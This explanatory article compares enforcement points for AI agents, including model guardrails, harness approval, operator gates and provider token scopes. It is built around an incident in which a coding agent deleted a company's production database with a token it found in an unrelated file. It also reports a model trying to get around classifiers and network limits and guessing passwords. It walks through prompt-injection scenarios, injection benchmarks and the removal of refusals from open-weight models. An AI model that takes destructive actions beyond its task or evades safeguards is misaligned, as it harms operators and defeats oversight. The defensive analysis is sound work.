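# Where to check AI agents: at the resources they use or inside the agent

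## The places where an agent's action can be checked

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Most of what an agent does takes place on systems that other people run, such as a mail service, a cloud database or a card network. The agent sends requests to these systems, and each request can be checked at several points along the way. Security engineers call the place where a request is allowed or blocked an *enforcement point*, and they were arguing about where to put it long before language models existed. Agents add a difficulty because a model can produce a damaging request that no user wanted and no attacker planted.

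That happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its database with the cloud company Railway. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database while working on another task.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a day later. He says the agent was working in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway. To do so it needed a *token*, a piece of data that a caller presents to show what it may do, and it found one in a file unrelated to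 the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing custom web domains. With a single request, the agent deleted the production volume, which held live customer data, and its backups in nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old.

The *operator*, here PocketOS, is the person or organisation that runs the agent. A *resource*, here the volume, is anything outside the agent that it reads or changes. The *provider*, here Railway, runs the resource.

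### The model

The request started as text that the model produced. The model's input contained the user's task, the files it had opened, and written rules from Cursor and PocketOS. Such rules are one kind of *guardrail*, a safeguard on the agent's side. Other guardrails include refusal training and filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

One rule that Crane quotes forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code. The deletion plainly broke the spirit of the rule but not its letter, because the agent sent its request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions, instead of using git. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had broken the rule and had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the model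 wrote it on request after the event, so it is weak evidence about what produced the action.

A check at this stop can take into account the purpose of the work. The user had given the agent a routine task in staging. The agent decided on its own to fix the credential, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. The request it sent included none of this information.

Neither side's account mentions an outsider, but *prompt injection* could have led the agent to send Railway the same request. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Cursor's *Agent Security* lists it first among the causes of unexpected behaviour. An agent that follows such instructions becomes a *confused deputy*, a program with authority that someone with less authority can misuse, like the compiler in Norm Hardy's example.

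### The harness

A model cannot send anything by itself. The *harness*, the software around the model, carries out the tool calls that the model generates. Here the harness was Cursor's, and it could have intervened at two points, when the agent opened the file with the token and when it ran the command that deleted the volume.

Cursor's documented defaults let an agent read files without approval but require approval for terminal commands. Users can switch on automatic approval, though Cursor warns that its list of pre-approved commands is "not a security guarantee". Under the defaults, the agent could read the token without interruption, but the deletion should have produced a prompt. Crane does not say which setting PocketOS was using, so a person may have approved the command, PocketOS may have turned the prompts off, or the prompt may have failed. Crane points out that Cursor advertised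 "Destructive Guardrails" for production environments, and that a Cursor employee had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves more.

A person reading an approval prompt would have seen the whole command, including an operation whose name makes clear that it deletes a volume. But the volume appeared only as a string of characters, so someone who believed the work was confined to staging could have approved it.

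Cursor has since expanded its harness's checks, and on 29 May 2026 it made a mode called Auto-review the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Auto-review runs shell commands where possible in a sandbox that limits file access and network traffic. It sends most other calls to a classifier, a small model that judges whether they should go ahead. The sandbox's default list of permitted internet addresses covers common developer sites but not Railway's API, so the same command would probably reach the classifier today, unless the user had already allowlisted commands of that kind. Cursor says the classifier "can make mistakes".

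Since 1 October, Cursor has also offered a setting that asks before the agent reads files outside the project folder. It is off by default. It would have helped PocketOS only if the token was outside that folder, which is unclear from both sides' accounts. In its documentation, Cursor calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails".

### The token

The agent could open the file because Cursor was running under the developer's account, and on an ordinary computer a program can generally read whatever the user who started it can. Nobody had decided to give the agent that file. Computer scientists call this *ambient authority*, meaning power that a program has because of the identity it runs under and can use without specifying which permission it relies on.

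The agent found a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. By presenting the token, the agent passed two separate checks at Railway. *Authentication* establishes whose credential a caller is using, and *authorization* determines whether that caller may do what it asks to do. A token can limit what its holder may do by carrying a *scope*, a named permission such as "read mail". Choosing narrow scopes is one way to follow the principle of *least privilege*, which is to give each program only the access its task requires. This token was for editing web domains but could also delete a database, which falls far short of that principle, and the two companies disagree about how it came to exist.

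Crane writes that Railway did not scope tokens by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root" (root is the Unix account with full access). In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists four kinds of credential, from broad to narrow, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab adds that "the right scope existed", but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which scope to pick.

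Railway's *Public API* documentation and its pages on permissions go most of the way to settling this.

| Credential | Where it works | Limit on what it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach | None beyond the user's own rights |
| Workspace token | One workspace, with all its projects | None; comparable to a workspace administrator |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No choice of permitted operations |
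| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user picks | Viewer, member or admin level |

Crane was wrong about environments, because a project token for staging could not have touched production, but largely right about operations. The three kinds of token that a user creates by hand differ in where they work, but none lets the user choose what it can do. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equal to administrator access.

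Railway's defence is also weaker than it first looks. PocketOS wanted a token for custom domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the closest fit among the three hand-made tokens was a project token for the production environment. But a Railway customer, 0xsikipon, reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes. So PocketOS could have picked the narrowest token and still left a credential on disk that could destroy the database.

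The exception in the table is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on their behalf. Its permissions vary across services. *Scopes & User Consent* describes Railway's version, in which the user picks the projects and approves a level of access. Viewer access would presumably have blocked the deletion. Railway (2026) announced this version in January, before the incident, and admitted that users of integrations had until then needed to create a token with the right scope by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". But the OAuth check did not apply to the older type of token. A Railway employee told brezzy1337 in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that personal API tokens bypass it entirely.

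Customers had noticed the gap too. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread that mariocodesforfun started, another user asks for a read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when working with AI agents.

### Railway's API

At the last point where the action could be checked, Railway's API received a valid token, an operation name and a volume ID. Railway could have looked up more in its own records, such as the environment the volume belonged to, but the request did not include the task or the reason for the deletion. According to Abdelwahab, the API ran the call exactly as it would have run one from an automated build script.

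Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume in its web dashboard. The agent used the API, which lacked this safeguard and deleted volumes immediately.

Railway closed that difference within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would also stay reversible for 48 hours. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. It also recovered the data, though for more than 30 hours it could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane had read in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site copies against disasters, and the old API call had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery.

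Abdelwahab also promised to look again at how users choose tokens. Railway's current instructions for AI agents include the line "Choose the narrowest token that does the job", but Railway still offers the same three hand-made token types.

The 48-hour delay is a modest but good safeguard. The same token would still authorize the same request, but the operator has two days to notice a bad one, whether it came from an agent's mistake, a faulty script or a thief. The delay doesn't protect against a request that copies data out, because nobody can undo a leak.

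Other providers have changed the authorization decision itself. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a ceiling that administrators of its data platform can set on what an agent does for a user. The agent can do only what both the user's roles and the ceiling allow. If the roles permit reading and deleting but the ceiling permits only reading, the agent can only read. The ceiling applies only while an agent is active, so the provider has to be able to detect when one is, whereas Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other script's.

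### Three placements

An agent's action can be checked in three places. The first is inside the agent, which includes the model's training, its instructions, and anything the harness does before it carries out a call, such as Cursor's approval prompt. The second is an *operator gate*, a check that the operator runs outside the model and that every tool call must pass. The third is the resource, where the provider decides whether to allow the action.

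Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions an operator gate at PocketOS. Such a gate could have used the facts that the token was for domains and that the day's work was in staging, which Railway did not know. But it would have had to cover the terminal, because the agent sent an ordinary web request from the command line, and a gate that checks only a list of approved tools would not have checked that request.

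Abdelwahab's post has the same problem when it recommends Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools, which the post says means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a safe set of tools doesn't restrict an agent that has another way to get access. By Abdelwahab's own account, the agent at PocketOS "skipped past" the protections Railway had built by going directly to an older route.

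Crane instead argues that because "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", enforcement has to happen in the provider's API and token system. The premise is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion: if a model can ignore its instructions, the check should sit outside the model. A sandbox in the harness and an operator gate are also outside the model, so putting the check at the resource requires a further reason.

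The incident suggests a reason to check at the resource. If someone had copied the token to another laptop and sent the request from there, it would have bypassed both Cursor's prompt and any gate on PocketOS's network, but Railway's API would still have had to accept or refuse it. An operator could answer that a well-built gate keeps the only copy of the token, leaving none on disk to copy. A check at the resource also depends on the provider, whose own systems can fail, as Railway's did in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intruder decrypted some customers' stored variables.

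## The case for safeguards built into the agent

Developers who put most of their effort into the model and its filters start from the purpose behind a request, which Railway's API lacked. Only the agent has the user's goal and every step taken so far, while an operator gate usually has only the facts that somebody wrote down for it in advance. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar mostly favours controls outside the model but concedes that software that monitors computers for attacks has the same limitation. It "sees execution, not intent", so an agent that deletes the wrong directory looks normal to it.

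Safeguards built into the agent also apply at every service it uses. An agent may use dozens of services in a week, many with permissions as coarse as Railway's, and a better model behaves better at all of them from the day the operator switches to it. The services don't have to redesign their tokens or even know that agents exist. Prompt injection can be just as widespread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to pick a target.

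Finally, an agent can do a lot of damage using only the permissions it needs. An assistant that answers email must be able to read and send email. If hidden text in a message gets it to forward private correspondence to a stranger, it uses only the access the user meant to give. A narrower token wouldn't have prevented this, but a model that ignored the hidden text would have.

### How the safeguards work

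After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further on how to behave. In *refusal training*, they reward it for declining requests that break their rules and for helping with requests that only sound alarming. These are hard to tell apart for agents, because a network's owner and an attacker can ask for the same security scan. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in a coding test, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). In ordinary conversation, it refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05%.

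Those two rates don't always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests run without the extra safeguards the company uses in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Refusal training deals with users who want to do harm. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from a document, so developers also train the model to rank instructions by their source. The model receives everything as one long text, in which the harness marks each part as the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages or tool results. The operator normally ranks above the user, and both rank above tool results. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict. A user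 might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an order to email a file to someone. Developers reward the model for treating that order as part of the page's content and continuing with the summary.

This ranking is a learned habit. An operating system can refuse a program that lacks a permission, but a language model processes the marks and the text in the same network, so a low-ranked sentence can still influence the output. Developers therefore keep looking for sentences that get through. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that it could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models were already scoring near the maximum on common robustness tests.

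Classifiers, like the one in Cursor's Auto-review, can inspect the main model's inputs as well as its outputs. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to flag text in tool results that looks like an injected instruction before the main model acts on it. Some of its products also offer an auto mode, in which a second classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

Other classifiers look for misuse by the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. However, Anthropic accepted in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version that Fable's classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

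The last safeguard is a person who approves tool calls, as in Cursor's default for terminal commands. McKerchar would require such approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deploying code, changing firewall rules or sending email.

### How well current models resist injection

Most of the published figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its September card. The July card for Opus 5 has the detailed numbers.

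One of its tests is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses hidden text to try to get an agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The attacks came from a competition, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

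Other companies' models did much worse. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of them, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against Luna, another variant of GPT-5.6. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the set-up doesn't obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

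Testing a model on attacks collected in advance can make it look safer than it is, because a real attacker can try something new. So Anthropic also ran three tests with attackers who refine their methods. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
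|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The added safeguards are the probes in the first two rows and auto mode in the third. The coding result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the automated attacker was trained against earlier models and Anthropic used it against Opus 5 without retraining it.

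These are large improvements for one model generation. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the models rank differently from test to test. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the coding and browsing tests but did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Claude Mythos 5 did well on that benchmark, yet 29.7% of the browsing attacks succeeded against it when it ran without safeguards.

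Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instruction ranking and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. The indirect rate matters more for agents, and it means that almost three in a hundred of those attempts succeeded. It can't be compared with Anthropic's rates because the attacks were different.

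PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the newest benchmark from outside the developers, is less reassuring. It tests whether an attacker can steal data, plant ransomware or manipulate a system during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it gains from alarming results, just as developers gain from reassuring ones. Its finding is still compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can resist one set of attacks well and another badly.

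Older results show how quickly these scores change, and even a score of zero covers only the attacks tried so far. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. VentureBeat reported that its successor, Opus 4.6, blocked all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026. A few months later, 7% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test, probably because the attacks had improved rather than because the model had got worse.

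### What a low rate is worth

Critics reply that a low success rate per attempt doesn't guarantee safety against repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At Opus 5's coding rate of 0.56%, 200 attempts would break a scenario about 67% of the time, or 27 scenarios out of 40. Only 13 were actually broken, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios while others withstood every attempt. However, an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario can keep returning to it.

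The perfect browsing score has limits too. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic says the attackers refine their attacks against the model, but doesn't say whether they could also practise against auto mode.

McKerchar cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all 12 defences examined. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

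Anthropic responds that its tests are harsher than real conditions, where an attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. McKerchar agrees that the best-known attacks so far are mostly research demonstrations, but cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

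The answer works well for an attacker who goes after one company. It works less well for a poisoned web page. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it succeeds about 200 times, and no single operator sees repeated attempts. (The 0.2% comes from unusually strong attacks, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

Defenders can also layer safeguards. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. The browsing test strongly supports this. Auto mode cut Mythos 5's attack success rate from 29.7% to zero, so the filters around the model mattered far more in that setting than the model's own resistance. The probes alone did less in the coding test, where they cut Opus 5's rate by about two thirds but hardly changed Mythos 5's.

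Some developers don't rely on the model alone. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compares the most effective injections to social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. The guidance advises designing the system so that the damage stays small even when an injection succeeds.

These figures cover only agents under attack, but an agent can also go wrong without an attacker, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. How models behave when something blocks their task is better evidence about such failures. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and were aimed at finishing the user's task. In one case, an early version guessed passwords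 after an accidental logout. Opus 5 also ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is "much less likely" than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. That improvement would have helped PocketOS more than any gain against prompt injection. But having the context makes a good decision possible without ensuring one. The agent that deleted the database guessed, even though it had the user's goal and the whole chain of steps available.

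### Agents that lack the safeguards

An improvement to one model protects every service, but only from agents that run on that model. A service provider generally can't tell whether a request came from Opus 5 with auto mode on or from a weaker model in a hastily written harness. The probes and auto mode are features of particular Anthropic products, so developers who build directly on the model may have to supply an equivalent. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic advises these developers to add their own safeguards.

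Refusals can also be removed. During development, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. In a test that asked models to run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 attempted the work and the finished version refused, though both had the ability. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, so an outsider can train it further to remove the refusals. Refusals then give a provider no protection against an attacker using that model.

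Supporters can concede this and keep most of their case. PocketOS was using a mainstream product from a large company and had good reason to want the safeguards on. Mistakes and prompt injections harm honest operators like PocketOS, and a better model helps them immediately. Refusal training cannot solve the separate problem of someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards.

### Approval fatigue and the rule of two

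People who are asked to approve too many of an agent's actions stop reading the requests. McKerchar calls this *approval fatigue* and writes that "humans rubber-stamp when asked too often". McKerchar gives no measurements, but the claim fits most people's experience with cookie notices.

The usual reply is to ask people for approval less often. McKerchar recommends approving safe and frequent actions automatically and having people review the rare and irreversible ones. Cursor's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode similarly leave much of the screening to a classifier. The hard part is then deciding which actions are safe. A filter that checked only the program's name would have grouped the PocketOS deletion with thousands of harmless web requests.

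McKerchar also suggests tying each approval to a single request with a passkey or fingerprint. That stops an agent from faking or reusing an approval, but it can't make the person read what they are approving.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do in the first place, so that neither the model nor the person has to be right every time. McKerchar describes a piece of design advice called the *Agents Rule of Two*, under which an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

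- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems
- it can change things outside itself

An agent that reads incoming email and looks up customer records would then have no way to send anything, so an attacker couldn't use it to do damage. An agent that updates those records would take instructions only from staff, which would deny an attacker a way in. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, is a more elaborate attempt to contain a model that has been fooled. It puts the final decision on each action outside the model.

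The rule takes little effort to apply and doesn't depend on anyone's resistance figures. But it makes agents less useful, since people mostly want agents that read their data, understand outside material and then act, which takes all three properties. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because the agents could do too little. The rule also addresses only injection. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but neither side mentions any untrusted input. On those facts, it had two of the three properties, so the rule would have let it run.

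## The case for a gate run by the agent's operator

An operator can put a check between the model and its tools, accepting that a fooled model will sometimes propose a harmful action. The check is ordinary software that follows rules the operator has set. Hidden text in an email can still change what the model proposes, but it can't change which actions the rules allow. The check also works with any model the operator uses.

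Cloud companies already sell such gates. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* advises Amazon's cloud customers to check each tool call at a gateway before it runs, "regardless of how the agent arrived at the call". The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. A clinic could, for example, let clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. Operators can first log the rules' decisions without enforcing them, to see how much legitimate work the rules would block.

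A gate can be a separate gateway like this one or a library inside the same program as the harness. Either way, the operator writes the rules and no call can skip them, unlike with Cursor's approval prompt.

### One refund through ScopeGate

Most agent software already limits an agent to a list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a list that includes a refund tool doesn't restrict who gets the refund or how large it can be. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, also checks the values in each call.

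Suppose a shop's support agent reads an email with hidden instructions, and the model proposes a $60 refund to the attacker's account. The shop allows refunds of up to $100. ScopeGate has five stages:

1. The gate checks that the operator's policy covers the refund tool. It does, so the call goes on. A tool missing from the policy, or a misspelled name, would stop here.
2. The gate compares the values in the call with lists of permitted values. The attacker's account isn't on the list of verified accounts, so ScopeGate refuses the refund.
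3. If the model had named a verified account, the gate would next check that the amount was an ordinary number between zero and $100.
4. It would then look for an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key has to come from the surrounding software, not from the model.
5. Only a call that has passed every check goes through. Anything else, including an error in the gate itself, counts as a refusal.

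The amount check has to handle NaN ("not a number"), a special value in programs. Any test of whether NaN is greater than something returns false, so an early version of ScopeGate that used a simple greater-than test let NaN through. The current version accepts only a finite number within the range.

All of this fails if an attacker can edit the lists. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even when the operator drafts it in advance. AWS is less strict and lets customers generate rules from plain-language descriptions.

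*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent, a design in which the agent's own model writes the policy for each task, and found that attacks got through on 14 of 15 open-weight models. This is a reason for caution, but most of those models were small, and Progent put their policies straight into use, while an AWS customer can review a generated rule first.

### What common toolkits check

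Mellafe Zuvic also read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized before running it. LlamaIndex, for example, confirms that the tool exists and then runs it with whatever values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit lets the operator restrict the permitted actions and the API key, but within those limits it passes along the amount and customer the model chose.

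In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker, and ScopeGate refused the same call. The finding is about defaults, since developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. The audit also left out Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

The gap matters more the more often models propose such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic used injections that presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. So a gate should be worth most to operators who use cheap models for large volumes of work. But individual models varied widely, from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the action every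 time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. Mellafe Zuvic also gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

The tests of ScopeGate itself are tiny. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks. In a 40-round test, an attacking model was told why each call was refused and could adjust its next attempt, but ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls. It also allowed all 10 harmless calls. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the gate and the tests, so these aren't really fair samples. Even if they were, the adaptive attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 10%, and the rate of wrongful refusals as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

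The small number of attacks matters less than it would in a test of a model, because the gate always makes the same decision on the same call and anyone can read its rules. Having only ten harmless calls is a bigger gap, because an operator with thousands of refunds a day needs to know how many legitimate ones the gate will block.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) provides independent support for checking values. Its gate also checks where each value came from. Switching off the checks on values raised the attack success rate on one model from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of completed tasks hardly changed.

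Unlike ScopeGate, ToolFence also limits how often the agent can use a permission. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten $90 refunds to a verified account would all pass if each had its own idempotency key. In simulated banking tasks, ToolFence admitted 45% of unauthorized calls without the limit and 6% with it. The team deliberately included repeated calls in that test, so the result is weak evidence of how much the limit would help with real traffic.

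### Permissions that shrink during a task

A gate that judges each call separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. An agent may have good reason to read a ledger and to write to a supplier's support desk, but if it can do both, it can leak the ledger. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, is a design for gates that take earlier steps into account.

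Under this model, each task gets its own credential, which expires no later than the task ends. The operator writes a template in advance for each kind of task. An agent has only the permissions allowed by all three of the template, the authority of the person or system that started the task, and the resource owner's policy. The agent can't expand these permissions. When it reads data that the policy marks as protected, its permissions shrink and stay reduced until someone authorizes a new task. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

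The design has two enforcement points. The harness checks tool calls, and a network control checks outgoing connections, including those from programs the agent starts.

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night:

1. A scheduler starts the task. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch a settlement report from the company's payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post one summary to the finance team's channel. Its credential works only together with a key that the harness holds and the model never receives.
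2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
3. The harness and the network control remove access to the processor and its support desk. Both must confirm the change before the harness releases the report. If either fails to, the report stays where it is.
4. The agent reads the two ledgers. A memo in one of them contains planted text that tells it to attach the full account history to a support case.
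5. The model tries to do so. The harness refuses, and the network control would also refuse a direct connection to the support desk.
6. The agent posts its summary. The posting tool accepts only a reference to a stored result, and the format of that result has room for a status and some totals but not for free text.

This works because, in step 3, the route to the support desk closes before the model has any protected data to leak, so it doesn't matter whether the memo fools the model. The Agents Rule of Two would forbid this agent altogether, because it reads outside material, has access to the ledgers and posts messages. The ratchet lets it run by first removing most of its outward access.

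The ratchet mainly defends against leaks. The memo could still cause the agent to report that the ledgers match when they don't, since a field for totals can hold a wrong total. The ratchet can also block legitimate work. If the agent finds a real discrepancy in the ledgers, it can no longer report the problem to the support desk, and someone has to authorize a new task.

Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will refuse harmless actions and suggests using the record of refusals to improve the templates. People would then review templates and a few high-risk actions instead of approving every step, which should reduce approval fatigue. But Silverlock describes an architecture and reports no trials, so how often it would interrupt legitimate work is unknown.

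### Deciding what a task may touch

Someone still has to decide what each task needs, which is a lot of work in a large company. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), Google's proposal from May, gives part of this work to AI. Fixed rules set a minimum level of security. Above that, a "reasoning engine" allows the action, refuses it or issues a challenge, depending on who is asking, what they are working on and how sensitive the data is.

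In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. Google's older checks, based on identity and device, would allow this. Beyond Zero applies a rule that such documents require a matching work assignment, and the employee who prompted the agent works only on regional sales accounts. The employee must confirm that they intended the access and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If they can't, and a slower analysis of their recent activity also looks suspicious, the system cuts off some or all of their access.

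The AI does much of its work in advance, because long reasoning would delay a request too much. It works out facts that a fast rule can then use, such as an employee's assignments and a document's sensitivity.

Silverlock would rather "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge", but considers the two approaches compatible. Silverlock also warns that an attacker can use the same text that fools the agent to influence a system's guess about intent, which is a good reason to keep Google's fixed rules underneath. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but gives no figures.

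*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves the decision to people and aims to make permissions easier to express. It arranges resources in a hierarchy. A calendar, for example, might divide into years, months and days. A permission combines one part of the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026. For each call, a function written for that application lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains.

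An agent with permission to read June could therefore look up its user's free days in June. If it asked for June and July together, AC4A would refuse the call because the permission doesn't cover July. AC4A would also refuse to let it add an event in June, because creating is a different action from reading. The same permission applies if the agent uses the calendar's web page, where AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not see. By contrast, a rule about one tool wouldn't apply if the agent reached the same data another way.

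AC4A's weak point is the function that lists what a call needs. If it lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will allow more than the user intended. Sharma and Grossman mapped Outlook's calendar page without Microsoft's help, but such a mapping can break whenever Microsoft changes the page. For an API, they see the application's developer as the natural person to write the mapping. An operator's gate would then depend on the provider's knowledge of its own system. AC4A also can't yet easily express a condition like "purchases under $200", which ScopeGate's money check handles directly.

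### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) checks each action against the origin of its data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the design with the example of a user who wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague.

One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to the colleague. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Hidden text in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes.

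A permitted step could still do harm if it used a distorted value. So CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It could refuse to send the summary, for instance, if the recipient had no right to read the notes.

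CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks researchers have tried on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. Across 15 models, Xu and colleagues counted 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts with CaMeL, compared with 2,322 without a defence.

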